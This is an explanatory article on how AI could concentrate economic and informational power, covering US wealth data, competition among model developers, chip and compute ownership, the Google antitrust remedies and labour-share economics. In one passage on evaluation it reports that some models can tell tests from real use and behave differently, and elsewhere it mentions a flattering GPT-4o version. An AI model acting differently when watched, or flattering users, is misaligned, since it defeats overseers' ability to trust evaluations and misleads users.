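# How AI Could Entrench Inequality and Manipulate Opinion: Mechanisms and Evidence

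## What does it mean for AI to concentrate power, and how could one tell?

AI-driven concentration of power is the prospect that artificial intelligence will give a small number of people, companies or governments far more control over everyone else. Writers on the subject describe an economic route and an informational one. If machines do more of the work, their owners may collect more of the income, and a few companies may come to control things that every other business needs. If people get more of their news, advice and arguments from AI systems, the companies and governments behind those systems may gain influence over what people believe. The opposite is also possible, since cheap AI could bring skills and knowledge to people who could never afford them before. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, sketched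 economic futures of both kinds and declined to predict which would come about.

### Power and its two forms

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs adapt this to AI in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, where an actor has power to the extent that it can secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Power in this sense is an ability that a company can have without ever using, which makes it hard to measure. Researchers mostly measure the resources behind it, such as wealth, market share or audience size, and infer power from those. Concentration is relative, so power can become more concentrated even as everyone becomes more capable. This would happen if AI doubled what every household can do and multiplied what one company can do by fifty.

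Economic power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants by controlling income, assets, markets or inputs that others need. Informational power is the ability to shape what other people see, know and believe. Stead and Hobbs call this epistemic power, and treat political and military power separately. People with one kind of power can use it to gain some of the other. For example, a rich person can buy a newspaper, and a newspaper with many readers can charge advertisers to reach them.

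People arguing about AI and inequality often confuse three conditions that need different evidence: inequality, entrenchment and lock-in. If one of a town's two bakers earns twice as much as the other, that is inequality, a difference at one moment from which we can predict little about next year. Entrenchment means that an advantage produces further advantage and so becomes harder to contest. For example, the richer baker spends the profits on a shop beside the station, where sales to commuters raise the next year's profits further. Lock-in is entrenchment so strong that nobody can contest or reverse the advantage. By this stage, the baker owns the region's only flour mill and every suitable shop, and the council that could force a sale depends on the baker's taxes.

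Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or choices through communication, whether fair or unfair. A dentist who talks a patient into flossing has persuaded the patient. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement, as when a shopping site shows a sale countdown that restarts with every visit. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intention. A neighbour who passes on the wrong date for an election is spreading misinformation, even in good faith. If the neighbour knows the date is wrong, it is also disinformation. An experiment can therefore show that AI persuades people without showing that it manipulates them, and even a large amount of misinformation may persuade nobody.

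### How companies make and run an AI model

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, the developer's computers work through an enormous collection of text. At each point, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words or word fragments, and the computers adjust the weights slightly to make the one that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text fluently, though it does not yet reliably follow instructions.

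In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, ratings from people or other models, and problems with checkable solutions. The company also shapes the model's tone, what it refuses to do and how it handles disputed topics at this stage, so the choices of a small team can reach every user. Improvements in capability come increasingly from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Over 100 experts contributed to that report, which reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI.

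When someone uses the finished model, the weights normally stay fixed. The computers calculate probabilities for the next fragment of text, pick a fragment, add it to the text and repeat until the answer is complete. Developers can often get better answers by letting a model do more of this calculation before it replies.

All of these steps use compute, the processing capacity for training and running models, most of it in specialised chips in data centres. Hyperscalers are the few companies that own the largest cloud data centres. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls, and can change the model, raise its price or withdraw it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it and post-train it to behave differently, but running a large model for many users still takes a lot of chips.

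### The measures

The Gini coefficient summarises inequality of income or wealth in a number from 0, where all have the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. To calculate it, take every possible pair of people, average the gaps between them, and divide by twice the mean:

G = (average gap between two people) ÷ (2 × mean)

A single number such as the Gini coefficient doesn't show where in the distribution the inequality lies. Two countries can have the same Gini coefficient even though the poorest people are unusually poor in one and the richest are unusually rich in the other.

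The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets. Pay can rise even as the labour share falls. If national income grows from 100 to 200 while the labour share drops from 60% to 40%, workers' income rises from 60 to 80 and owners' income rises from 40 to 120. How far AI moves these shares depends partly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers when the relative cost of the two changes. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the cost of machines relative to wages leads firms to raise the ratio of machines to workers by about 2%.

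Market share is one company's portion of a market, so it depends on how that market is defined. Stead and Hobbs put the chipmaker Nvidia's share at 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, and report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. The first figure measures one quarter's sales, the second accumulated capacity. Neither is enough to show how freely a company can raise its prices, which also depends on whether customers can switch and rivals can enter. New rivals are least likely to limit prices in a natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the market at a lower cost than two or more could.

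Researchers usually measure informational power as a shift on an attitude scale. They ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message or talking to a chatbot. The effect is the average change in that group minus the average change in a comparison group that had no such message or conversation. If the first group moves from 50 to 57 and the second from 50 to 52, the effect is 5 points. That average could mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in ten moved 50 points and the rest didn't move. A rating taken a few minutes after a conversation also doesn't show how the person will vote in a month.

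### The starting point in the United States

Barr said in a July 2026 speech that the bottom half of US households held less than 3% of household wealth (what households own minus what they owe), the top tenth 59% and the top thousandth 15%. The 59% figure does not match the Federal Reserve data that Barr cited, and looks like a slip for 69%. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) uses the same data series and reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the richest 1% held 32.5% and the next 9% held 36.4%, which makes 68.9% for the top tenth. CBS News reported that in the third quarter of 2025 the top 1% owned 31.7%, roughly as much as the bottom 90% combined, which leaves about 68% for the top tenth.

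| Households | Share of US wealth, second quarter of 2026 | Average wealth compared with the national average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 15.0% | 150 times |
| Rest of the top 1% | 17.5% | 19 times |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 4 times |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 0.7 times |
| Bottom 50% | 2.3% | 0.05 times |

These shares imply a Gini coefficient for wealth of at least 0.75. The true value is higher because the calculation treats all households within a group as equally rich. Income is less unequal. Barr reported that the top fifth of households earned 52% of income in 2024, while the bottom fifth earned 3%.

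The quarterly figures are estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that staff combine quarterly national totals with a household survey held every three years, interpolate between surveys and forecast beyond the latest one.

It is unclear how much of this is related to AI. The top 1%'s share of wealth rose from 22.5% in 1990 to 31.9% at the end of 2025 (CT Mirror, 2026), and Thomas Piketty's separate estimates show it rising since the 1970s, long before modern AI. The stock market is a plausible recent link. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the top 0.1% keep more than half of their assets in stocks and mutual funds, whose prices rose largely because of AI and technology companies. But the Federal Reserve's method assumes that every group owns the same mix of stocks, so its data cannot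 show who owns the AI companies.

The same data are evidence of inequality but only weak evidence of entrenchment. As Osmonbekov points out, the Federal Reserve counts whichever households are in the top group each quarter and does not follow the same families over time. The top group's share can rise even while many of the households in it change. High inequality has also reversed before. Piketty puts the share of the top 1% at nearly half in 1928 and 1929, after which it declined for decades, and he told Stateline that "politics can revert quite quickly".

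The United States is also only one country, and Barr ranked it the sixth most unequal in the G20, a group of large economies. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that income inequality is falling worldwide and that no company earns as much as 1% of global output. Even so, 80,000 Hours considers AI-enabled concentration of power one of the world's most pressing problems because of what more advanced systems might do.

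### The causal claims

The worry about AI and power combines nine claims. Some could be true while others are false.

- High costs and economies of scale will leave control of frontier models to a few companies.
- As machines take over more work, a larger part of national income will go to the owners of capital.
- People, firms and countries with better AI will pull further ahead of those with worse AI or none.
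- Automated decisions about jobs, loans and public services will repeat the disadvantages present in the records behind them.
- AI can change many people's beliefs cheaply, which favours whoever can afford to deploy it.
- AI products can steer their users' choices without the users noticing.
- The owners of AI systems, and governments with a hold over those owners, can decide what the systems tell people about politics and news.
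- AI makes misinformation so cheap and convincing that it changes beliefs or election results.
- Economic and informational advantages will feed one another until nobody can contest them.

There are also counterclaims, which need evidence as much as the nine claims above. 80,000 Hours itself notes that strong competition could keep giving consumers better models, that lagging developers might catch up, and that AI could make governments more transparent. Barr adds that AI might become a cheap commodity and might help the least experienced workers most.

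### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence of whether AI has an effect today, and how large it is, comes from studying what happened to pay, prices, decisions or opinions after people began using a deployed system. This evidence captures things that a laboratory leaves out, such as competitors, bored users and employers who change their plans. But it is hard to establish cause this way. If wages fall in a trade that has adopted AI, a recession might be responsible, so the most convincing studies compare similar people or firms with and without the system. Companies also hold much of the necessary data and can refuse to share it.

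Laboratory experiments come second. Researchers randomly assign people to use AI or to a comparison group, so they can be fairly confident that AI caused any difference between the groups, but the result may not carry over to ordinary life. In one experiment that Barr cites, professionals wrote short reports faster and better with AI, and those who had done worst without it improved most. This is good evidence that AI can narrow performance gaps on a writing task. It doesn't show whether pay gaps will narrow, since that depends on whom employers then hire and what they pay them.

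Tests of the models themselves have a similar problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which results on standard tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. Some models can distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to the review's press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A model that treats its users fairly in a test may therefore not do so in a product.

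Historical parallels rank third. They are the only evidence that covers complete cases, from a new technology to the fortunes it created and whether those fortunes lasted. But there are few cases, and a writer can choose the ones that suit the argument. 80,000 Hours gives two examples of technology moving power away from the groups that held it: the printing press helped shift power from the church to city merchants, and factory machines shifted it from landowners to capitalists. It also says AI may break this pattern because earlier machines each replaced particular kinds of labour, whereas AI could replace many kinds at once.

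Theoretical argument is the weakest kind of evidence for this purpose. Only a formal model can show exactly which conditions would make the labour share fall, and so what to measure, but it cannot show that those conditions hold. Scenarios are weaker still. 80,000 Hours describes an invented company, Apex AI, which automates its own research in 2029 and whose executives can dictate terms to other countries by 2035, and presents the story as an illustration of the mechanism.

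The ranking of evidence changes for claims about the future. Nobody can observe a future lock-in or stage one in a laboratory, so claims about it rest on history, theory, and any signs of entrenchment from systems already deployed. Findings about current systems also become outdated quickly. A study that found no effect from a 2023 chatbot is sound evidence about that chatbot but much weaker evidence about its successors.

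## Will a few companies control advanced AI?

Only three or four companies compete to build the most capable AI model: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI (Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*). Many others build somewhat less capable models. The leaders' economic power depends on how quickly the others catch up and on who controls the chips and data centres they all need.

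### Forces towards concentration

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found fierce competition among model developers. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model in September 2023, and by November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original version. But they also described several forces that could eventually leave the market to one or a few firms.

Training is a fixed cost. The developer pays it once, whether the model has a thousand users or a billion. Spending on compute for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, and the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. The market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra leave open whether it will grow faster than training costs.

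Shortages of chips and talent make it even harder for new companies to enter the market, and each shortage worsens the other. Engineers prefer employers with enough compute for cutting-edge work, so a newcomer usually has to hire people away from the leading companies and pay them a premium. Training more specialists takes years. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves fewer people at universities to teach the next group.

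Another possible advantage is user data. A popular model collects more conversations, the developer uses them to improve it, and the better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this loop exists but is not the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from user data can even benefit a lagging firm if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. Habit may matter more, since people who are used to one chatbot are slow to try another.

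Vertical integration means that one company operates at several stages of production, such as owning data centres and building models. Such a company can charge lower prices because it doesn't pay another firm's profit margin at each stage, and it can refuse to supply its rivals. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and a developer of competing models, could use its position to strangle OpenAI. That hasn't happened. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. OpenAI can now choose between suppliers, although Google and Amazon also build models.

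The last force is AI that speeds up AI research. If models write code and run experiments, the lab with the best internal model can build its next one faster, and its lead may grow with each round. This requires models to improve at least as fast as research gets harder. Korinek and Vipra argue that if that condition held for long enough, one lab could move so far ahead that it dominated the market.

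### A worked example

Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion, customers want a billion units of its output, and each unit costs $1 to serve. A single firm spends $2 billion in total, or $2 a unit. If two firms each train a model and serve half the market, each spends $1 billion on training and $500 million on serving, which comes to $3 a unit. For any number of equal firms:

average cost = cost of serving one unit + number of firms × (training cost ÷ total units)

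Economists call costs like these subadditive, and a market with such costs is a natural monopoly. It tends to become an actual monopoly too. If two firms have both paid for training, each can gain customers by undercutting the other at any price above $1, and at $1 neither recovers the $1 billion it spent on training. A firm that foresees this stays out, so the firm already in the market can charge well over $2.

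The legal scholar Tejas Narechania applied this reasoning to AI in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), and extended it with Ganesh Sitaraman in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In Goldstein and Salib's summary, Narechania and Sitaraman argue that high training costs and low costs per answer favour a single supplier, and that the user-data loop then makes its lead impossible to overcome.

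If a follower matches the model six months later for $100 million and spends another $500 million serving half the market, its average cost is $1.20 a unit. At a price of $1.50, the follower earns a profit of 30 cents a unit, while the leader, selling the other half, recovers only a quarter of its training cost from those sales.

This is still a natural monopoly by the formal definition, because the leader and the follower together spend $2.1 billion and one firm alone would have spent $2 billion. But the waste has shrunk from $1 billion to $100 million, and the leader can no longer hold its price far above $1.20 once a follower can enter. The cost and speed of imitation therefore matter more than whether the market meets the definition.

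### The case against natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib give two reasons to expect that other companies can stay close to the leader while spending far less. First, by an estimate they cite, better techniques have roughly halved the cost of training a model of a given ability every eight months. Second, performance rises slowly with compute, following a power law, so doubling performance takes many times the compute. A company that spends a tenth as much as the leader therefore ends up only a little behind.

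Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a much better model, and reported training costs of just over $5 million. Critics object that this figure leaves out the research needed to learn how to train the model so cheaply. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

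Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small relative to the market, and that this ratio is what matters. In their worked example, if customers wanted ten billion units instead of one billion, the average cost per unit would be $1.10 with one firm and $1.20 with two, leaving plenty of room for a second firm. For OpenAI, they compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5 with about $5 billion for serving users and expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025.

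But the $1 billion in Goldstein and Salib's comparison leaves out most of the fixed cost. Epoch AI cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's compute that year about evenly between research and development and serving users. This suggests OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on research and training. Some of that money went to future models and failed experiments, which a company has to pay for if it wants to lead, though a follower can avoid them.

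Goldstein and Salib argue that user data is now nearly irrelevant to improving AI models because the method of improvement has changed. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends on engineers building good problems and virtual environments. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again for work like an electrician's, where a model might have to learn by watching people on real jobs.

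This is a good answer to the user-data argument, which Korinek and Vipra had already given little weight. It is a weaker answer to worries about concentration in general, because reinforcement learning needs engineers to build the environments and compute to run the attempts. Both are scarce, and the leading companies already have them.

Goldstein and Salib also argue that some market power is useful. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, in which firms innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working, but not so much that they can't profit. Suppose customers in the worked example buy the billion units evenly over a year. The leader sells 500 million before the follower arrives, and can recover its $1 billion from those sales by charging $3 a unit. If the follower arrived on the first day, the leader would lose most of its investment, so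 nobody would want to train the first model.

This arrangement is healthy only if the lag is long enough to pay for new models and short enough to limit the leaders' power. Competition also doesn't guarantee that control is widely spread. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies have automated about 6% of the world economy. Each earns $10 trillion a year in revenue and keeps only 1% as profit. None has market power, but Goldstein and Salib still consider all four immensely powerful.

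### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of capability. On this index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of about three months.

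One pair of models in Epoch AI's data closely resembles the worked example. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 and used about one-eleventh of the training compute. However, Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative, and the uncertainty range for each score spans about ten points.

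Better techniques can explain only part of such a saving. If they halve costs every eight months, costs fall by about 40% in six months and take more than two years to fall tenfold. The follower must also have saved in other ways, such as accepting a slightly weaker model, using methods others had published, or training on a stronger model's answers.

The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and in September that they were about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Lags tend to be longer on private benchmarks, which keep their questions secret. Developers can train on public questions, or on very similar ones, so public tests may overstate the abilities of models that are good mainly at tests.

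These comparisons leave out most of the models that leading labs have not released, some of which are stronger than anything on sale. Epoch AI's list includes one, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but outsiders can't measure most of them. Suppose a lab uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and competitors match it four months after release. Customers see a four-month lead, but the lab has had seven months of better help with its own research. Competitors that catch up quickly limit prices much more than they limit the research feedback loop, because a company can keep its best model for itself.

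The price of using AI models has fallen quickly. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens (words or word fragments), while the more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 in August 2025. They date the o3 price to January, but Epoch AI lists o3's release as April, so the eightfold fall took about four months. Korinek and Vipra report that the cost of a given amount of GPT-4 output fell by 92% in less than 20 months. The cost of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and models that reason at length use more.

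Low prices also don't guarantee that competition will last. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through years of rapid entry, fierce competition and heavy losses, which eventually drove out most firms and left the survivors earning monopoly profits. Model developers that charge barely more than it costs to serve each user could be at an early stage of the same process. The history of xAI shows how expensive it is to keep competing. One of its models ranked among the top three within 17 months of the company's founding. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, though it is also expanding Colossus 2.

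### The dispute over distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than discovering good answers through reinforcement learning, because the stronger model's developer has already paid to find them.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), one US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with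 American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The disagreement matters because the case against natural monopoly is weaker if followers depend heavily on distillation. A leader could then lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking distillation, or by selling access only to customers it trusts. Followers cannot distil a model that its developer keeps private. Leaders can do little to stop followers who catch up mostly through their own engineering and published methods.

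### Chips and data centres

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. They agree that these markets look much more concentrated than the market for models, and say that a chip or cloud company could capture the gains from cheap AI even if model developers could not.

Nvidia designs most AI chips. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that it had 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centres. Stead and Hobbs put its share at 83% in the first quarter of 2026, but their figure covers AI chips in general, including those that aren't graphics processors, such as the ones Google designs for itself. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Nvidia lost 15 percentage points of market share. Its competitors AMD, Intel and Google are all trying to sell more AI chips.

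Competition between chip designers does less to spread control of manufacturing. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes both Nvidia's most advanced chips and Google's, so a customer who switches from one to the other still depends on TSMC. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits. A new competitor has to master specialised techniques and pay high fixed costs before it can sell anything, so copying these manufacturers takes far longer than copying an AI model.

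Ownership of the finished chips is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta had about 10%, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft together had at most about 61%, somewhat less than the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs give.

Ownership doesn't show how much compute each developer uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta use much of theirs for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column compares each estimate with the worldwide total of about 16 million H100 equivalents in operation.

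| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

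The five developers together used about 38% of the world's AI compute. The world total is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how long new chips wait to be installed. If only 12 million chips were running, the five developers' share would be about half. In either case, no single developer came close to controlling the world's AI compute. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the largest user.

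These shares may rise quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic began with 20% of the world's compute between them and those growth rates continued, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't offer this as a forecast. Once the two companies had absorbed the spare capacity, they could keep up that pace only if the whole industry built chips and data centres faster, which would take dramatic economic changes. Compute is already scarce enough that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Developers have had to pay more for chips even as the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen for buyers.

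### Competition remedies

Korinek and Vipra suggest different remedies for different forces. Governments could weaken the user-data loop by creating public datasets or making companies share data. Common technical standards would make it easier for business customers to switch models, and regulators could examine exclusive cloud contracts and investments as closely as mergers. To slow the research feedback loop, governments could require leading labs to publish results and give outsiders early access to their best tools. Some of these measures have serious drawbacks, since sharing data can violate users' privacy and publishing research can spread dangerous capabilities.

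Narechania and Sitaraman would go further and treat AI developers somewhat like railways or electricity companies. Regulators could control their prices and products, and the government could finance competitors or build a public alternative. Goldstein and Salib reply that price and quality rules suit a settled technology. They argue that even the best experts disagree about how to improve AI, so it is better for many companies to try different approaches. They also doubt that a state-funded developer could get scarce engineers and chips without outbidding private ones. Their objections apply much less to rules that help rivals enter the market, and they accept that such rules are compatible with their argument.

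The main test of such rules so far is the US government's case against Google over internet search. In August 2024, a federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive distribution agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). Google had paid companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. A rival with an equally good product would still have had trouble reaching users, and the same could happen to a rival AI model.

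ChatGPT did not exist when the antitrust case against Google began in 2020, but AI was central to Judge Amit Mehta's decision on remedies in September 2025. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. The court barred exclusive contracts for Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and Google's AI chatbot app, Gemini, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. Under the text reproduced by Picker (2025) in *Antitrust*, Google may not stop a phone maker or browser company from also distributing a rival's AI product, or make payments for one of its apps depend on the placement of another.

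Google must also give competitors some of its search index and data on how users interact with results. Fortune (2025) reported that Mehta wrote that the size of the index gave Google an advantage over small search engines and newer AI products such as ChatGPT, and that sharing it would "narrow the scale gap". This remedy could help AI developers whose products search the web for answers, but it doesn't give them chips or engineers.

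The court refused to make Google sell Chrome, and it let Google keep paying for distribution as long as the contracts are not exclusive. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* notes that the government had asked for a ban on nearly all such payments. Mehta issued the final judgment on 5 December 2025, and its terms last six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025).

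Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that federal enforcers want the appeals court to reverse the decision to allow payments. The states argue that Google can otherwise use the profits of its past conduct to buy future defaults. Google wants the court to overturn the monopoly finding itself and argues that it competed fairly, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They are still arguing in the lower court about what the existing order requires, so it is too early to judge whether the remedies have helped rival AI products.

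Courts have been reluctant to break companies up. In a separate case over Google's advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to order a sale and instead imposed rules on Google's conduct, in a ruling made public in September 2026. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that both judges found illegal conduct and then left Google with the means to repeat it. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. US competition agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. They still have monopolisation trials against Amazon and Apple ahead.

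## If machines do the work, who receives the income?

Competition between AI companies can hold down their profits without raising anyone's wages. The money may instead go to customers through lower prices, or to whoever owns the chips, buildings and power stations that the companies use. The share of a country's income that goes to owners of any kind depends largely on whether machines need people to work with them.

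### Why more machines have usually raised wages

In a warehouse with ten workers and one forklift, a second forklift is very useful, but an eleventh has nobody to drive it. As forklifts become plentiful, each extra one adds less, so its owner can charge less rent for it. Drivers become scarce, so warehouses raise wages to attract them. If forklifts drive themselves, the eleventh is nearly as useful as the second. Owners can then charge nearly the same rent for it, and warehouses have no reason to compete for drivers.

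Economists often describe both cases with one formula, which assumes a constant elasticity of substitution:

capital share ÷ labour share = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^((s − 1)/s)

K is capital, L is labour, s is the elasticity and the constant a sets the starting shares. Suppose capital starts with one third of income, half as much as labour, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If s is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio of capital income to labour income falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and capital's share drops to about 5%. If s is 1, the exponent is zero and the share stays at 33%. If s is 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises to 1.58 and capital's share reaches 61%.

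The production function behind this formula also gives wages and returns. The table shows both after the tenfold increase in capital, relative to their starting levels.

| Elasticity (s) | Capital share | Output | Wage | Return on each machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 0.02 times |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | 0.22 times |
| 2 | 61% | 3.0 times | 1.7 times | 0.54 times |
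| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 83% | 4.0 times | unchanged | unchanged |

Even when s is 2, wages rise by about 70%. They stop rising only when machines are perfect substitutes for people.

The table is based on adding more machines of the same kind, but new kinds of machine can lower wages directly. If a robot does a job equally well for $5 an hour, no employer will pay a person much more than $5 to do it. *Uneven Growth*, a theoretical study of automation, adds that automation can raise the returns on existing wealth, which makes stagnant wages more likely for people at the bottom.

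### Piketty's claim about the past

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing unless wars, reckless heirs or heavy taxes interrupt it. The rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, so their fortunes grow faster than other people's. He also expected slower economic growth to increase capital's share of income. In his model, a country's capital divided by its yearly income eventually equals its saving rate divided by its growth rate. A country that saves 10% of its income and grows by 2% a year ends up with capital worth five years' income, or ten years' income if growth slows to 1%. If capital earns 5% a year in both cases, the slowdown raises the owners' share of income from 25% to 50%.

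But if a country's capital doubles relative to its income, the return on capital should fall. In *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, Rognlie (2014) argued that it would probably fall far enough to reduce capital owners' share of income. Rognlie took 31 published estimates of the elasticity from a 2008 review. Of these, 26 were below 1, and the median was 0.52.

Piketty needed an even higher elasticity than these numbers suggest, because he measured income after subtracting depreciation, the value that capital loses each year through wear and ageing. Suppose a machine earns 10% of its price a year and loses 5% in depreciation, leaving its owner 5%. If its earnings fall by a tenth, to 9%, the owner is left with 4%, a fall of a fifth. Diminishing returns therefore reduce income by a larger proportion after depreciation than before it. Rognlie calculated that Piketty's preferred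 elasticity of about 1.5 is equivalent to roughly 2.3 when income is measured before depreciation, as it is in most studies. Only one of the 31 estimates was above 2.

Piketty's evidence was that capital in rich countries had grown relative to income since 1970 while its share of income also rose. Rognlie found that housing explained the rise in capital's share. Across eight rich countries, housing's share of income rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points between 1970 and 2010, while the share of all other capital fell by 1.9 points. A later paper, Rognlie (2016), also attributed the whole long-term rise in capital's share to housing. More expensive land is a plausible cause. Higher land prices are a source of inequality, but they aren't evidence that machines easily replace workers.

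This criticism has two gaps. First, Nick Bunker, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read* (2014), pointed out that Rognlie's adjustment for depreciation doesn't protect labour's share of income when new technology makes capital cheaper. This is the relevant case for AI, although cheaper capital would reduce labour's share only if the elasticity were above 1 before the adjustment. Second, owners may have kept their returns up by other means. According to Equitable Growth's *Discussion of Matthew Rognlie*, Piketty left open whether easy substitution, rent-seeking by the rich or social norms had kept returns at 4% to 5%. A company with market power can raise its owners' share of income whatever the elasticity is.

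### The argument that AI will prove Piketty right

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, accept that Piketty was wrong about the past but argue that he will probably be right about the future. They note that countries with more capital per worker have tended to have smaller capital shares, and that most inventions save labour, which suggests labour has been the scarce input. But past estimates of how easily capital can replace labour come from a time when machines needed operators. If AI and robots can produce everything people want, or a close substitute for it, extra capital can be put to use without extra workers, and capital's share of income heads towards 100%.

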